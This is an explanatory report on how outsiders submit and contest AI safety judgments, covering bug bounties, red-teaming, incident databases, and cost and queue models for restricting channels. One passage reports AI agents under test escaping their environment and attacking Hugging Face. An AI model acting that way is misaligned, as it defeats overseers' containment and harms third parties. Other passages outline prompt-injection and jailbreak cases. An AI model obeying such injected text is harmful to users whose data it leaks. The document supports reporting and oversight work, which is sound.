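# Who may submit and contest AI safety judgments: balancing open participation against spam and capture

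## How outsiders' reports and challenges enter AI safety work

AI safety judgments are decisions about whether an AI system behaves dangerously, how serious a defect in it is, and whether somebody has to fix it. The company that built the system makes most of these decisions. Its staff cannot find every problem, so AI developers, some regulators and several public databases also take reports from outsiders such as security researchers, academics and ordinary users. Some outsiders later dispute the resulting decisions.

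A *channel* is any standing route by which people outside a decision-making team send in such findings or disputes. An *open channel* accepts them from anyone without prior approval, and a *vetted channel* accepts them only from people the operator has selected or approved. Open channels draw false reports and sometimes organised manipulation. A *restriction* is any rule that limits who may submit or contest, how often, or on what terms. Restrictions keep out some of the false reports and manipulation, but they also turn away people who have found real problems, and they can give control of the process to the companies it is meant to check.

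### The life of a submission

On 17 November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor reported a flaw in the web page where developers building on OpenAI's models read logs of past conversations. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, an attacker could plant instructions in material that an app's AI model would later read, a technique called prompt injection. A developer who then opened the log of that conversation would unknowingly send the user's private data to the attacker, even if the app had blocked the model's answer.

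OpenAI runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of real defects, and its rules state in advance which products and defects qualify. Bugcrowd, a company that hosts such programmes for many clients, receives the reports. PromptArmor submitted its report to the programme. Three days later it added step-by-step instructions for reproducing the defect, and it answered questions on three further days. Bugcrowd's staff handled *triage*, the first sorting of submissions by validity and urgency. On 4 December the report's status changed to "Non-Applicable" and the case closed.

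That closure was in effect the judgment as well. Bugcrowd tells researchers that the customer, in this case OpenAI, makes the final decision on whether to fix an issue, but OpenAI had not seen the report. A *challenge*, meaning a formal or public dispute of a judgment already made, might not have reached OpenAI either if it had gone through Bugcrowd. Bugcrowd's *Request a Response* allows a researcher whose report has the status "Not Applicable" to ask Bugcrowd for a re-evaluation, but not to ask the customer. PromptArmor instead published an article. OpenAI saw it, confirmed the defect and reopened the report on 22 January 2026, seven weeks after the closure. This account is PromptArmor's own, though the firm concedes that prompt injections are hard to triage because they fit poorly into existing classifications of vulnerabilities.

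Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, had a similar experience with the same programme. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes how ChatGPT showed him what looked like a stranger's medical records. A reviewer closed his report as "Not reproducible", and a follow-up was marked as a duplicate. After a further submission, OpenAI's internal review found a real technical issue that occurred "only in narrow conditions". The report eventually received the top severity rating and a $2,000 award. OpenAI did not confirm that the text was another user's data, though Uzonyi makes stronger claims on that point. PromptArmor had published on its own initiative, but OpenAI controlled what Uzonyi could publish. For a time it authorised him to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award; his longer summary later appeared on Bugcrowd's site.

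Both researchers submitted their reports without trouble, but their findings were lost at triage. Easy submission alone is therefore weak evidence that a channel works well.

### Four kinds of channel

Bug bounties serve the companies that pay for them and cover what those companies consider defects. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 40% ran a bounty and another 16% had a disclosure programme, which takes reports under published rules without paying. About 36% had no reporting channel. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Policies mostly refused *jailbreaks*, and only three of 11 mentions made them eligible. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Google said it refused them because a jailbreak affects only the user's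 own session and a complete fix may be infeasible.

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that are not conventional security vulnerabilities, such as third-party text that hijacks an AI agent. OpenAI's own safety and security teams triage the reports, and jailbreaks remain out of scope. In May, Anthropic (2026) moved its unpaid vulnerability reporting into a bounty on HackerOne.

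A *red-teaming programme* accepts much of what the bounties refuse. The developer recruits people to attack a model or its safeguards and uses the results to strengthen them. Some of these programmes now pay for findings as bounties do, so the labels overlap. OpenAI (2026) offers selected applicants to its biology programme $50,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an invite-only programme from May 2025, which succeeded an earlier one and sought attacks on the filters around its Claude models.

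*Flaw and incident reports* are usually submitted through a form, without a reward. They may go to a developer, to a body that coordinates security fixes across companies, or to a public database. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, lists system designers, policy researchers and the general public among its users. It asks people to submit an event even if they are unsure it qualifies, and editors then accept or reject the submission.

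In an *outside evaluation*, a group examines a system or an event and writes its own conclusions, mainly for people who do not want to rely on the developer's word. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call in-house evaluations first-party, contracted ones second-party, and those done without a contract third-party. Third-party evaluators run a legal risk because a company's terms of service may forbid the techniques that reveal flaws. Longpre and Appel therefore ask developers for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to act against people who test in good faith.

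Real cases do not always fit the scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the event (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They published 91 pages under their own names, but OpenAI had chosen the period they studied and supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

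### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

The reports a channel accepts depend on a few terms that different communities use differently. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems before building their own. Their paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), defines a *flaw* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it gives weapons advice when the user presents the question as part of a story.

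An *incident* is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, such as the attack on Hugging Face. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and which term people use depends mostly on their profession. Safety engineers speak of hazards, such as a legal drafting tool that invents court cases, even if no lawyer has relied on one yet. Security professionals speak of vulnerabilities, usually with an attacker in mind. The log page that PromptArmor reported is a typical example.

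Operators define an incident differently. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes near harm as well as actual harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event qualifies. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not qualify, because the built-in safeguard worked. The first case might be only a hazard under the definition in *FLARE-AI*, which requires actual harm, loss or a policy violation for an incident. The guide also instructs editors to record public allegations without ruling on whether every claim is true, so an entry is not a finding against the company it names.

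A *valid report* describes a real problem within the channel's scope, so its validity depends on both the system and the channel's rules. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (fluent but false model output) from its policy on cataloguing security vulnerabilities and directs people who find them to other channels. A reviewer who rejects such a report under that policy may be applying the rules correctly even though the problem is real.

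### The right to submit and the right to challenge

An operator can accept reports from everyone but let only some people contest the outcome. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* sets out a procedure for researchers who think a company has broken its own published terms or departed from industry standards. HackerOne asks the company to try to settle the matter within three business days and may escalate if that fails. But only researchers with a "signal" above zero can use the procedure. Signal is HackerOne's measure of how well a person's past reports have held up. A newcomer can therefore file a first report with an open programme, see it rejected, and have no access to mediation.

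Bugcrowd allows researchers two requests for a response per submission, including any they withdraw. The older trial procedure in Bugcrowd's *Making an Appeal on a Submission* allowed only one appeal per submission, and only for some researchers, but it sent the appeal to a different member of the triage team. For someone in PromptArmor's position, a new reviewer would probably have helped more than a second request.

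In the opposite arrangement, access to the evidence is restricted but anyone can contest the conclusions. Only METR and Redwood received OpenAI's transcripts, but anyone can dispute the published reports without permission. Forlini raised a small challenge, pointing out that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment on this. Without the underlying evidence, challengers can often do little more than point out what is missing.

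### Spam and capture

*Spam* consists of submissions that have no valid content but take reviewers time to check, whether or not they are sent in bad faith. A user who mistakes data made up by a chatbot for another person's real data, and sincerely reports it, can take as much of reviewers' time as a fraudster. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) reports that low-quality submissions to Node.js, a widely used server software project, had increased for years and over the winter holidays exceeded what the security team could handle.

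Vetting reduces the number of people who submit reports, but those who pass can still submit poor ones. OpenAI's biology programme may pay smaller sums for partial successes, which gives testers a reason to submit borderline results. Challenges can also become spam, and HackerOne withdraws the right to mediation from people who abuse it.

*Capture* is control of a process by a party with a stake in its outcomes, so that its judgments serve that party. In a vetted channel, the operator picks the people, the question and often the evidence, which gives it a fairly obvious way to capture the process. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to events between 7 and 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach had begun in May. This is not evidence of capture, since the window covered the core of the attack, the findings were uncomfortable for OpenAI, and METR praised the access as a precedent.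 But a developer that wanted a mild verdict could get one by choosing which dates the reviewers examine.

Both submitters and operators can abuse open channels. An organised group can send the same complaint under many names, a tactic called a *Sybil attack*, so that the number of reports is misleading. The operator can accept reports from anyone but control everything that happens to them afterwards. In Uzonyi's case, only OpenAI could check its internal records, and it also controlled the award and what he was allowed to say. This position made capture possible, but OpenAI used it to confirm a fault in its own product, which is evidence against capture in this case.

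Reviewers can misjudge a report even without spam or capture. Nothing in PromptArmor's account suggests that Bugcrowd's triagers had a stake in rejecting the report, and a simple mistake explains the closure well enough. Spam and capture are still connected, because restrictions look reasonable when reviewers are overloaded, and each restriction gives the operator more say over who gets a hearing.

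### When polish stopped being evidence

Reviewers used to be able to judge a report partly by how well it was written. A clear write-up with technical detail and a careful account of the consequences took hours and some knowledge, so people with nothing to report seldom produced one. Language models now write such text in seconds, so polish no longer shows that the sender did any work. Checking a report has not sped up to match, because somebody still has to set up the system, follow the steps and see what happens.

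The platforms' rules give some sign of the change. HackerOne asks researchers not to paste long "possible impact" passages from ChatGPT into mediation requests. Piao and colleagues found two vendors whose policies address researchers' use of AI, including a requirement to disclose when a model helped create the report. These rules are evidence that operators have noticed the problem, but they don't show how large it is, and Node.js says its own trouble began years ago. A machine-written report may also be accurate, since a researcher who writes poor English may use a model to describe a real flaw.

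AI products add a further difficulty because a model may have invented the evidence in a report. Uzonyi points out that a genuine leak and a fluent fabrication can look identical from outside. He proposes that when a report contains specific, consistent personal data, the company should check it against its own records before closing the case. Another option is to ask for a demonstration that the reviewer can repeat. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for example, requires attacks that hijack agents to succeed at least half of the time. This rule removes a lot of guesswork, but it would exclude a serious failure that occurs once in a hundred attempts. PromptArmor's experience also suggests that a valid report may be rejected even when it includes reproducible steps.

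### Where current channels stand

The channels below range from open to vetted. Node.js is a conventional software project, but its rule falls between the two, and AI programmes could also adopt it.

| Channel | Position | Who can submit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Open | Anyone who thinks an event may qualify |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Open | Anyone with a vulnerability report, through HackerOne or a direct form |
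| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Mostly open | Researchers who apply through the public programme; no jailbreaks |
| Node.js on HackerOne | Restricted by record | Researchers with a signal of at least 1.0; newcomers must contact the team elsewhere |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Vetted | Applicants whom OpenAI selects, on a rolling basis |
| Anthropic's safeguards bounty (May 2025) | Vetted | Invited researchers, who can apply for an invitation |

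## Estimate what an open channel costs and what a restriction would lose

An operator deciding how open or vetted a channel should be can start by measuring both sides of the choice in reviewer hours. An open channel takes up reviewers' time with invalid reports. A restriction loses some valid reports, and the operator can estimate their value in hours too, for instance as the staff time needed to find the same flaws in-house.

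### A comparison in hours

The estimate needs five numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of reports that are valid | 15% or 5% |
| c | Hours needed to review one report | 3 |
| V | Value of a valid report, in hours | 40 or 400 |
| s | Share of valid reports that survive the restriction | 0.7 |
| f | Share of invalid reports that survive it | 0.2 |

A restriction stops an average report in one of two ways. With probability (1 − p)(1 − f) the report is invalid and the restriction stops it, which saves c hours. With probability (1 − s)p the report is valid and the restriction stops it anyway. The operator then loses V but also saves the c hours of review, so the net loss is V − c. The average gain per report is therefore:

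gain = c(1 − p)(1 − f) − (1 − s)p(V − c)

Suppose 15 of 100 reports are valid and worth 40 hours each. The restriction stops 68 of the 85 invalid reports, saving three hours on each, or 204 hours in total. It also stops 4.5 valid reports, at a net loss of 37 hours each, or 166.5 hours. The operator therefore gains 37.5 hours. If only five of the 100 reports are valid, the restriction saves 228 hours on invalid reports and loses 55.5 on valid ones, so the gain rises to 172.5 hours.

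| Valid share | Value of a valid report | Net value, open channel | Net value, restricted channel | Gain from restricting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40 hours | 300 | 337.5 | 37.5 |
| 5% | 40 hours | −100 | 72.5 | 172.5 |
| 5% | 400 hours | 1,700 | 1,332.5 | −367.5 |

In the middle row, the open channel is worse than no channel. Reviewers spend c/p hours for every valid report they find, so at a valid share of 5% they spend 60 hours to find a report worth 40. The last row has just as many invalid reports, but the restriction loses 367.5 hours because each valid report it stops is worth ten times as much. At a valid share of 5%, the restriction saves hours when V is below 155 hours and loses them when V is above it.

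Valid reports usually vary in value, so V is an average, and rare, severe findings can dominate it. Suppose 19 of every 20 valid reports are worth 40 hours each and the twentieth is worth 2,400. The average is 158 hours, just enough for the restriction to lose more than it saves. An operator who estimated V from a sample of 100 reports would see about five valid ones and would have a 77% chance of seeing no severe ones. In that case, the operator would estimate V at 40 hours and expect a comfortable gain from restricting.

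### Realistic values

Review cost is the easiest of the five to measure. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool curl, estimated that each security report occupies three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. That puts c between 1.5 and 12 hours, so the three hours in the example is fairly low.

The share of reports that are valid differs widely between channels. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) cites figures of 35% to 55% for the share of reports that were invalid on the bounty platforms of the time. At a valid share of 50%, the restriction in the example would bring a net benefit only if a valid report were worth less than 11 hours. Google's programmes may have a lower valid share, since *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) notes that most reports to them do not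 lead to a product bug.

The valid share can also change quickly. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, using language models to label them and people to check disagreements. Among reports that visibly involved AI and had received a verdict from maintainers, the valid share rose by almost five percentage points per quarter. They also note that curl's share recovered from under 5% to about 16% within months. With V at 40 hours, the restriction in the example stops being worthwhile once the valid share passes 18%, so a decision based on last winter's estimate may already be wrong.

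Operators rarely know s and f, and they can calculate only the ratio between them from the statistics that platforms publish. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) reports that the invalid share of submissions to HackerOne fell from 54% to around 25% after the platform limited who could submit and how often. If the limits alone caused the fall, f was about 0.28 times s, close to the ratio in the example. But s could have been 1 and f 0.28, in which case no valid reports were lost, or s could have been 0.5 and f 0.14, in which case half of them were. The lost reports could include some from people who read the rules and never submitted, a loss that wiki operators have also seen.

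V is the hardest to estimate. Bounties are a better guide than prices for finished attack tools. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker that reportedly offered $5–7 million for ways into an iPhone, but such a buyer pays for exclusive, working access, while a defender needs only enough evidence to make a repair. If an hour of staff time costs $100, the $2,000 that OpenAI paid Uzonyi equals 20 hours, and the $50,000 it offers for a universal jailbreak in biology equals 500. OpenAI's prices alone therefore span both values of V in the example.

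V should be net of the work of fixing the flaw, since the operator does that work only for valid reports. It should also reflect the reports that the restriction stops, which may differ from the average. If someone else would soon report the same flaw, the operator only learns of it later. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags describe an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues in which 30 people reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group had about a 95% chance of finding them all between them, so excluding 15 people at random would usually have lost nothing. This result favors restrictions, but real restrictions do not exclude people at random, and only one person may be in a position to notice an unusual flaw.

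### Delay

The count of hours above ignores that a report is less useful if it is reviewed next month instead of today. Stenberg says in *The pressure* (2026) that by May 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025, and that the reports were much better than before. The backlog grew unless the team handled reports about as fast as they arrived.

The simplest queue model shows how sharply the wait depends on the arrival rate. Suppose one reviewer can handle 10 reports a week on average. Let W be the average time in weeks that a report stays with the reviewer, including its own review, and let L be the average number of reports there at any moment. A new report finds L others ahead of it, and each of them, like the new one, takes a tenth of a week. So W = (L + 1)/10. L also equals the number of arrivals per week, a, multiplied by the time each report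 stays, so L = aW. Putting the two together gives:

W = 1/(10 − a)

At eight arrivals a week, on average, each report stays half a week and four are on the desk. At 9.5 arrivals, each stays two weeks and 19 are on the desk. A 19% increase in arrivals therefore quadruples the wait. At 10 arrivals or more, the model has no stable average and the backlog keeps growing.

The model assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate and that the reviewer takes them in order. It also assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that the time already spent on a report doesn't help predict how much remains. Nobody withdraws a report, and the channel has run long enough for the average wait to stabilise. Real reports arrive in bursts, which makes the wait longer than the model predicts. For example, curl averaged about two reports a week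 in early 2025 and then got eight in one week. Triage shortens the wait for urgent reports if the person doing it recognises them.

When 5% of submissions are valid, the restriction in the example lets through 22.5% of all submissions, which cuts arrivals from 9.5 a week to about two and the average stay in the queue to less than a day. The shorter wait can justify a restriction that would otherwise lose more than it saves. If a valid report loses d hours of value for every week it waits, the gain per report rises by pd(W₁ − sW₂), where W₁ is the stay in the open channel and W₂ the stay in the restricted one. In the case where V is 400 hours, the restriction then breaks even when d is about 38 hours, or just under a tenth of the report's value per week. A report of a flaw that attackers are already using could easily lose value that fast, though a report of a weakness that nobody else has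 noticed probably would not.

However, extra capacity may be cheaper. Six more hours of reviewing a week would raise the reviewer's capacity from 10 reports a week to 12. With 9.5 reports arriving each week, the average stay would fall from two weeks to under three days, without turning anybody away. This is the more natural remedy for a channel like curl's in May 2026, where many of the reports were good, if somebody will pay for it. Stenberg asked companies that use curl to fund more developers but did not expect much to change.

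### Which costs sort good senders from bad

An operator can also require money, time or effort to submit, in the hope that people with nothing to report will stay away. Economists have studied when this works. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers employers who cannot see how productive applicants are, so they look at education instead. He shows that education distinguishes applicants only if getting it is less of a burden for the more productive ones. He calls this signalling, though the usual term is *screening* when whoever receives the signal sets the test.

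His example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 each to an employer. An amount y of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find it worth meeting, so the employer can tell the groups apart. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart. Sorting can also be wasteful. In this example, if the groups were the same size and the employer had no education requirement, everyone would earn 1.5 and both groups would be better off.

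To screen reports, a cost must fall more lightly, after any refund or reward, on people whose reports are valid. If a channel requires a $20 deposit and returns it when the report proves valid, a sender who is 90% sure of the finding expects to lose $2, and one who gives it a 5% chance expects to lose $19. The deposit therefore sorts people by how confident they are, which helps against those who submit guesses in bulk. It does much less against sincere mistakes, and Stenberg thinks many of the people who send curl worthless reports believe they are helping. Reviewers' errors weaken it further. PromptArmor, whose valid report Bugcrowd closed, would have lost its deposit for at least seven weeks.

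A nonrefundable fee is the same for everyone, so it separates submitters only by how much reward they expect. Someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $500 bounty expects $5 on average and will pay any fee below that. A volunteer who reports a harmful chatbot answer through an unpaid form expects no reward, so even a $1 fee may deter them. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags mention an early proposal to charge testers for the cost of processing their reports, and say that nobody adopted it because it would keep many people out. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl but found it rather hostile for an open project, and handling the money would also be trouble.

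The effort of writing a careful submission met Spence's condition until language models could write the text. The best measurements of that change come from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Afterwards this advantage fell sharply, and tailored applications no longer predicted who would complete the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and an employer's reply fell by 52% after the same site introduced an AI writing tool. The decline also affected letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which workers had used it. Employers gave more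 weight to workers' past records instead, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

Bug reports seem to follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues found that reports had 2.25 times the odds of proving valid if their senders had used AI to reproduce the bug, and 1.42 times the odds if they had used it for diagnosis. Using AI to write the report made no such difference. These are associations, and careful people may be more likely to attempt a reproduction. Still, the result is what we would expect under Spence's condition. A working demonstration is fairly easy to produce if the flaw exists and very hard if it doesn't, whoever or whatever writes the text. Reviewers still have to run the demonstration, though, because maintainers rejected 23.5% of the reproductions that AI had generated, against 5.1% of the others.

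*Proof of work* requires the sender's computer to solve a puzzle before the channel accepts a report. Solving it takes many attempts, but the channel can check the answer in one step. The puzzle is equally hard whether or not the report is valid, so, like a non-refundable fee, it discourages sending many reports but doesn't otherwise separate good reports from bad. It also favours senders with powerful computers, who may not be the ones with something to report. Language models make it harder to decide how much the puzzle should cost senders. At the rates that Pesoli and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6, a run that reads 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and writes 5,000 costs about 63 cents, plus the cost of any other tools. A puzzle that adds ten cents would hardly matter to someone already paying that much per report.

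### Limits per person and free identities

Limiting how many reports each person may send looks fairer than charging them, but it requires knowing whether reports come from different people. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur proved that in computer networks with no central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under unrealistic conditions.

The proof covers each way of checking newcomers. The network might give every identity a task that uses up the resources of a minimal computer, such as solving a puzzle or storing a large file. An attacker with 50 times those resources can then pass as 50 participants. If the checks take place at different times, the attacker can pass any number of them, one after another, with the same machine. Existing members might instead vouch for new ones, but if a newcomer needs, say, three vouchers, an attacker who already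 controls three identities can create as many more as they want.

A reporting channel takes submissions over months, so it cannot test everyone at once, and the case without an upper limit applies. With a cap of two reports a week, someone with 50 accounts can send 100, while an honest researcher with five findings has to hold three back. The cap then lowers s and has little effect on f. Bans fail for the same reason. Stenberg points out that a new HackerOne user whose reputation suffers from a rejected report can open another account the next week.

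Douceur's result does not rule out per-person limits for a company that can act as the central authority. The company can check identity documents or rely on something others have checked, such as a payment account. These checks work to the extent that additional identities are hard to get, but they also deter people who need anonymity, perhaps including the developer's own employees. Requiring a minimum record of valid reports, as Node.js does, stops people from getting around a limit with new accounts, since those accounts have no record, but it also makes reporting harder for real newcomers.

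### Models of bounty rules

The formula for the gain treats s and f as fixed, but people change their behaviour when the rules change. The model by Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags accounts for this. In it, researchers divide their time between searching for flaws and checking what they find, and they submit every finding except those they know to be invalid. Under ordinary bounty rules they earn money for valid reports and lose nothing for invalid ones, so their best choice is to do no checking and leave it all to the company.

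They compared three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only researchers with a high enough share of valid reports, a rate limit caps the number of submissions, and a "validation reward" in effect deducts money for each invalid report. In their numerical example, a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing a report, and 20% of discoveries are valid. With identical researchers, the accuracy threshold improved the company's net benefit by up to 70%, the deduction by up to 69% and the rate limit by up to 55%. With two kinds of researcher, one worse at checking than the other, the largest improvements were 31% for the threshold, 52% for the deduction and 13% for the rate limit. The deduction did best in this second case because each researcher could decide how much checking was worthwhile. The rate limit was also the easiest to set badly, and a bad limit left the company worse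 off than no rule. When bounties were too low, none of the remedies helped.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that researchers care only about money and the value of their time, that they always get the right answer when they check a report, and that the company never misjudges one. Every valid report counts at the same average value, so blocking a catastrophic finding counts as no greater a loss than blocking a trivial one. The model also leaves out queues and people who open second accounts to escape a bad record or a deduction. The ranking of the remedies is therefore most credible for a paid programme with known participants and fairly uniform findings. The model is of little use for an unpaid channel that takes reports of harmful AI behaviour from the public, since there is no bounty to deduct from.

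There is less empirical work on the rules themselves. In their 2018 study, Laszka and colleagues collected the rules of 111 public programmes on HackerOne and had a usable history for 77. Programmes with longer descriptions tended to resolve more bugs and thank more researchers. Clear rules, such as a list of the kinds of finding that do not qualify, might raise the share of valid reports without excluding anyone. However, the study did not count the invalid reports each programme received, and companies that take security seriously may both write longer rules and attract more researchers.

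## Decide whether to restrict submission: what happened when wikis did

Wikis, which are websites whose readers can edit the pages, offer better evidence on what restrictions do. Many wikis have changed their rules on who may contribute. Their software keeps a public record of almost every edit, including bad ones that somebody later undid, so researchers can count good and bad contributions before and after the change.

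### Accounts for every edit

Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis hosted on Wikia (now Fandom), on subjects ranging from video games to food. Anyone could edit these wikis without an account until their administrators began requiring one. Accounts could be pseudonymous, so the new obstacle was small.

Wikis that adopted the rule probably differed from those that did not, so Hill and Shaw had no suitable comparison group. Instead, they compared each wiki's activity in the eight weeks before the change with its activity in the eight weeks after. They fitted a separate trend to each wiki and estimated how far activity jumped or dropped when the rule took effect.

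They judged quality by what other editors did. An edit counted as bad if someone later reverted it by restoring the page to exactly how it was before. Every other edit counted as good, even if it only added a comma. A stricter measure multiplied the number of words in each edit by the number of later versions in which they survived, up to seven. The table gives the estimates for a typical wiki.

| Weekly measure | Before | After | Change |
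|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits (later reverted) | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Good edits (not reverted) | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Words, weighted by how long they survived | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The rule stopped a much larger share of the bad edits than of the good ones, but good edits were so much more common that they still made up most of the edits lost. A typical wiki lost 242 edits a week, of which only 34 (14%) were bad.

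The rise in new accounts did little to make up for this, and it may not be real. It is not statistically significant if the largest wikis are left out, and more wikis had a decrease than an increase. The evidence for the fall in good edits is stronger, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 45%, though good edits rose on 50 wikis and fell on 86.

The study undercounts bad edits because when administrators delete a whole page of spam, its edits disappear from the public record. This makes the rule look less effective than it was. Administrators may also have adopted the rule during a burst of vandalism that would have died down anyway, which would make it look more effective than it was. Hill and Shaw looked for biases from the administrators' role and found no likely ones, but they could not rule them out. Two other studies they cite make the size of the loss plausible. In an experiment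 by Jay and colleagues, volunteers on a science website classified over 60% more items when they did not need an account. In an unpublished Wikimedia study, asking people to register cut overall productivity by 25–30%.

### Why registered editors also did less

Hill and Shaw's estimates imply that people who already had accounts made about 37% fewer good edits after wikis began requiring registration, even though they could edit as before. If registration were only a nuisance for newcomers, established editors should have done at least as much as before, and perhaps more, since they had less vandalism to clean up.

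Hill and Shaw's explanation is that edits by unregistered people prompt others to contribute. For example, someone adds a clumsy paragraph about a minor character, and a regular editor rewrites it and then fixes the rest of the page. Earlier research had found this pattern on Wikipedia. If the explanation is right, even poor contributions have some value. However, Hill and Shaw had no further information about the unregistered contributors and could not test the explanation directly.

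Part of the fall in good edits may reflect how edits were counted, because removing vandalism counts as a good edit and less vandalism leaves less to remove. But a typical wiki lost 208 good edits a week and only 34 bad ones, so this could explain at most about a sixth of the overall loss of good edits. Meanwhile, some account holders had presumably edited without logging in, and the rule would have moved those edits into the registered count, making the fall among existing account holders look smaller. That fall is therefore hard to dismiss, though its cause remains uncertain.

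### Wikipedia's trial with new articles

English Wikipedia restricted only the creation of articles, which had required an account since 2005. In 2011 its editors voted to try a stricter rule, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, refused. Kudpung (2018), a Wikipedia administrator, writes that unsuitable pages made up as much as 80% of a day's new articles. In 2017, when administrators were about to impose the rule with their own filter, the Foundation agreed to run it as an experiment.

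Wikipedia's autoconfirmed article creation trial ran from 14 September 2017 to 14 March 2018, according to its project page. During the trial, only accounts that were at least four days old and had made at least ten edits could create an article directly. The plan also included a month without the rule, during which editors would discuss the results. Newcomers could still edit existing articles immediately, and they could submit drafts of new ones to Articles for Creation, where volunteers review them before publication.

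The Foundation hired a researcher, Morten Warncke-Wang, to study the effects. The research page, *Autoconfirmed article creation trial*, lists 22 hypotheses. He tested most of them by comparing the trial's first two months with earlier years and with forecasts. One worry was that newcomers would leave. About a quarter of new accounts started by creating a page, so the number making a first edit might fall by as much as 25%, according to the project page.

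Newcomer activity did not fall measurably during the trial. People registered at the usual rate, about 5,000 a day. The share who made an edit within 30 days did not change, and those who did made at least as many edits on average as before. Warncke-Wang's *Post-trial Research Report* (2018) also found that 3.3% of new editors were active in both their first and fifth weeks, up from 2.8% in the same months of 2014–2016, but he could not tell whether the trial had caused the rise. These measures show that newcomers remained active, but they are weaker evidence of what newcomers achieved, because work on a draft counted as activity even if nobody ever published it.

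### What happened to the drafts

Much of the work moved to the draft reviewers. Based on earlier years, Warncke-Wang expected 53.9 draft submissions a day, but there were 137 a day during the first two months. The backlog of drafts grew faster than in any earlier period he examined. Meanwhile, the volunteers who check published articles had less to do. Their backlog of more than 14,000 articles shrank considerably, although most of that reduction came from a special effort between December and January.

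Few drafts became articles. The *Post-trial Research Report* puts the share at about 1.2%. *Recent Draft publishing rate* (nettrom, 2018), a database query that Warncke-Wang posted on the day the trial ended, gives 11.1%, or 3,771 of the 34,115 drafts started in five months of the trial. The higher figure is easier to trust because readers can see how it was calculated, but neither source explains the difference.

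Even the higher figure is only about 25 new articles a day. Before the trial, newcomers below the threshold created about 50 to 100 articles a day that survived, so Wikipedia may have lost dozens of acceptable articles a day. This comparison is rough, because experienced editors also write drafts and some newcomers probably waited four days and published their articles themselves. Warncke-Wang found no significant fall in the overall growth of articles, which suggests that the loss was small compared with that growth.

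An earlier study, *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014), helps explain why good drafts fail. It found that newcomers' success in creating lasting articles dropped in early 2011, around the time that drafting became common. Hardly anyone else saw the drafts, and in each of the first four weeks they attracted fewer edits from other people than articles that went straight into the encyclopedia. This was a bigger problem than slow reviews, which the researchers had first suspected, as reviewers dealt with 65.5% of submissions within a day. Newcomers also never submitted 29.4% of their drafts, perhaps because they did not understand that they had to.

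Rejecting articles was safer for reviewers because other editors publicly criticised them for accepting weak ones. Reviewers also judged subjects they knew little about. One author complained that a reviewer had declined an article for inadequate references even though it cited medical journals. The author asked for help on a page for medical editors, and a different reviewer accepted the article within an hour with the same references.

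In an update quoted in infoDOCKET's *Research Report Looks at Wikipedia Article Creation Trends* (2014), Wikimedia's own researchers agreed that steering newcomers towards drafts had substantially reduced the number of successful articles, but they blamed the review backlog. Both explanations could be right at different times, since the queue in 2017 was much busier than the one that Schneider and colleagues studied. They also reported that on Wikipedias where unregistered people could create articles, their articles survived more often than those of people who had just registered, so having an account was evidently not a sign of a better author.

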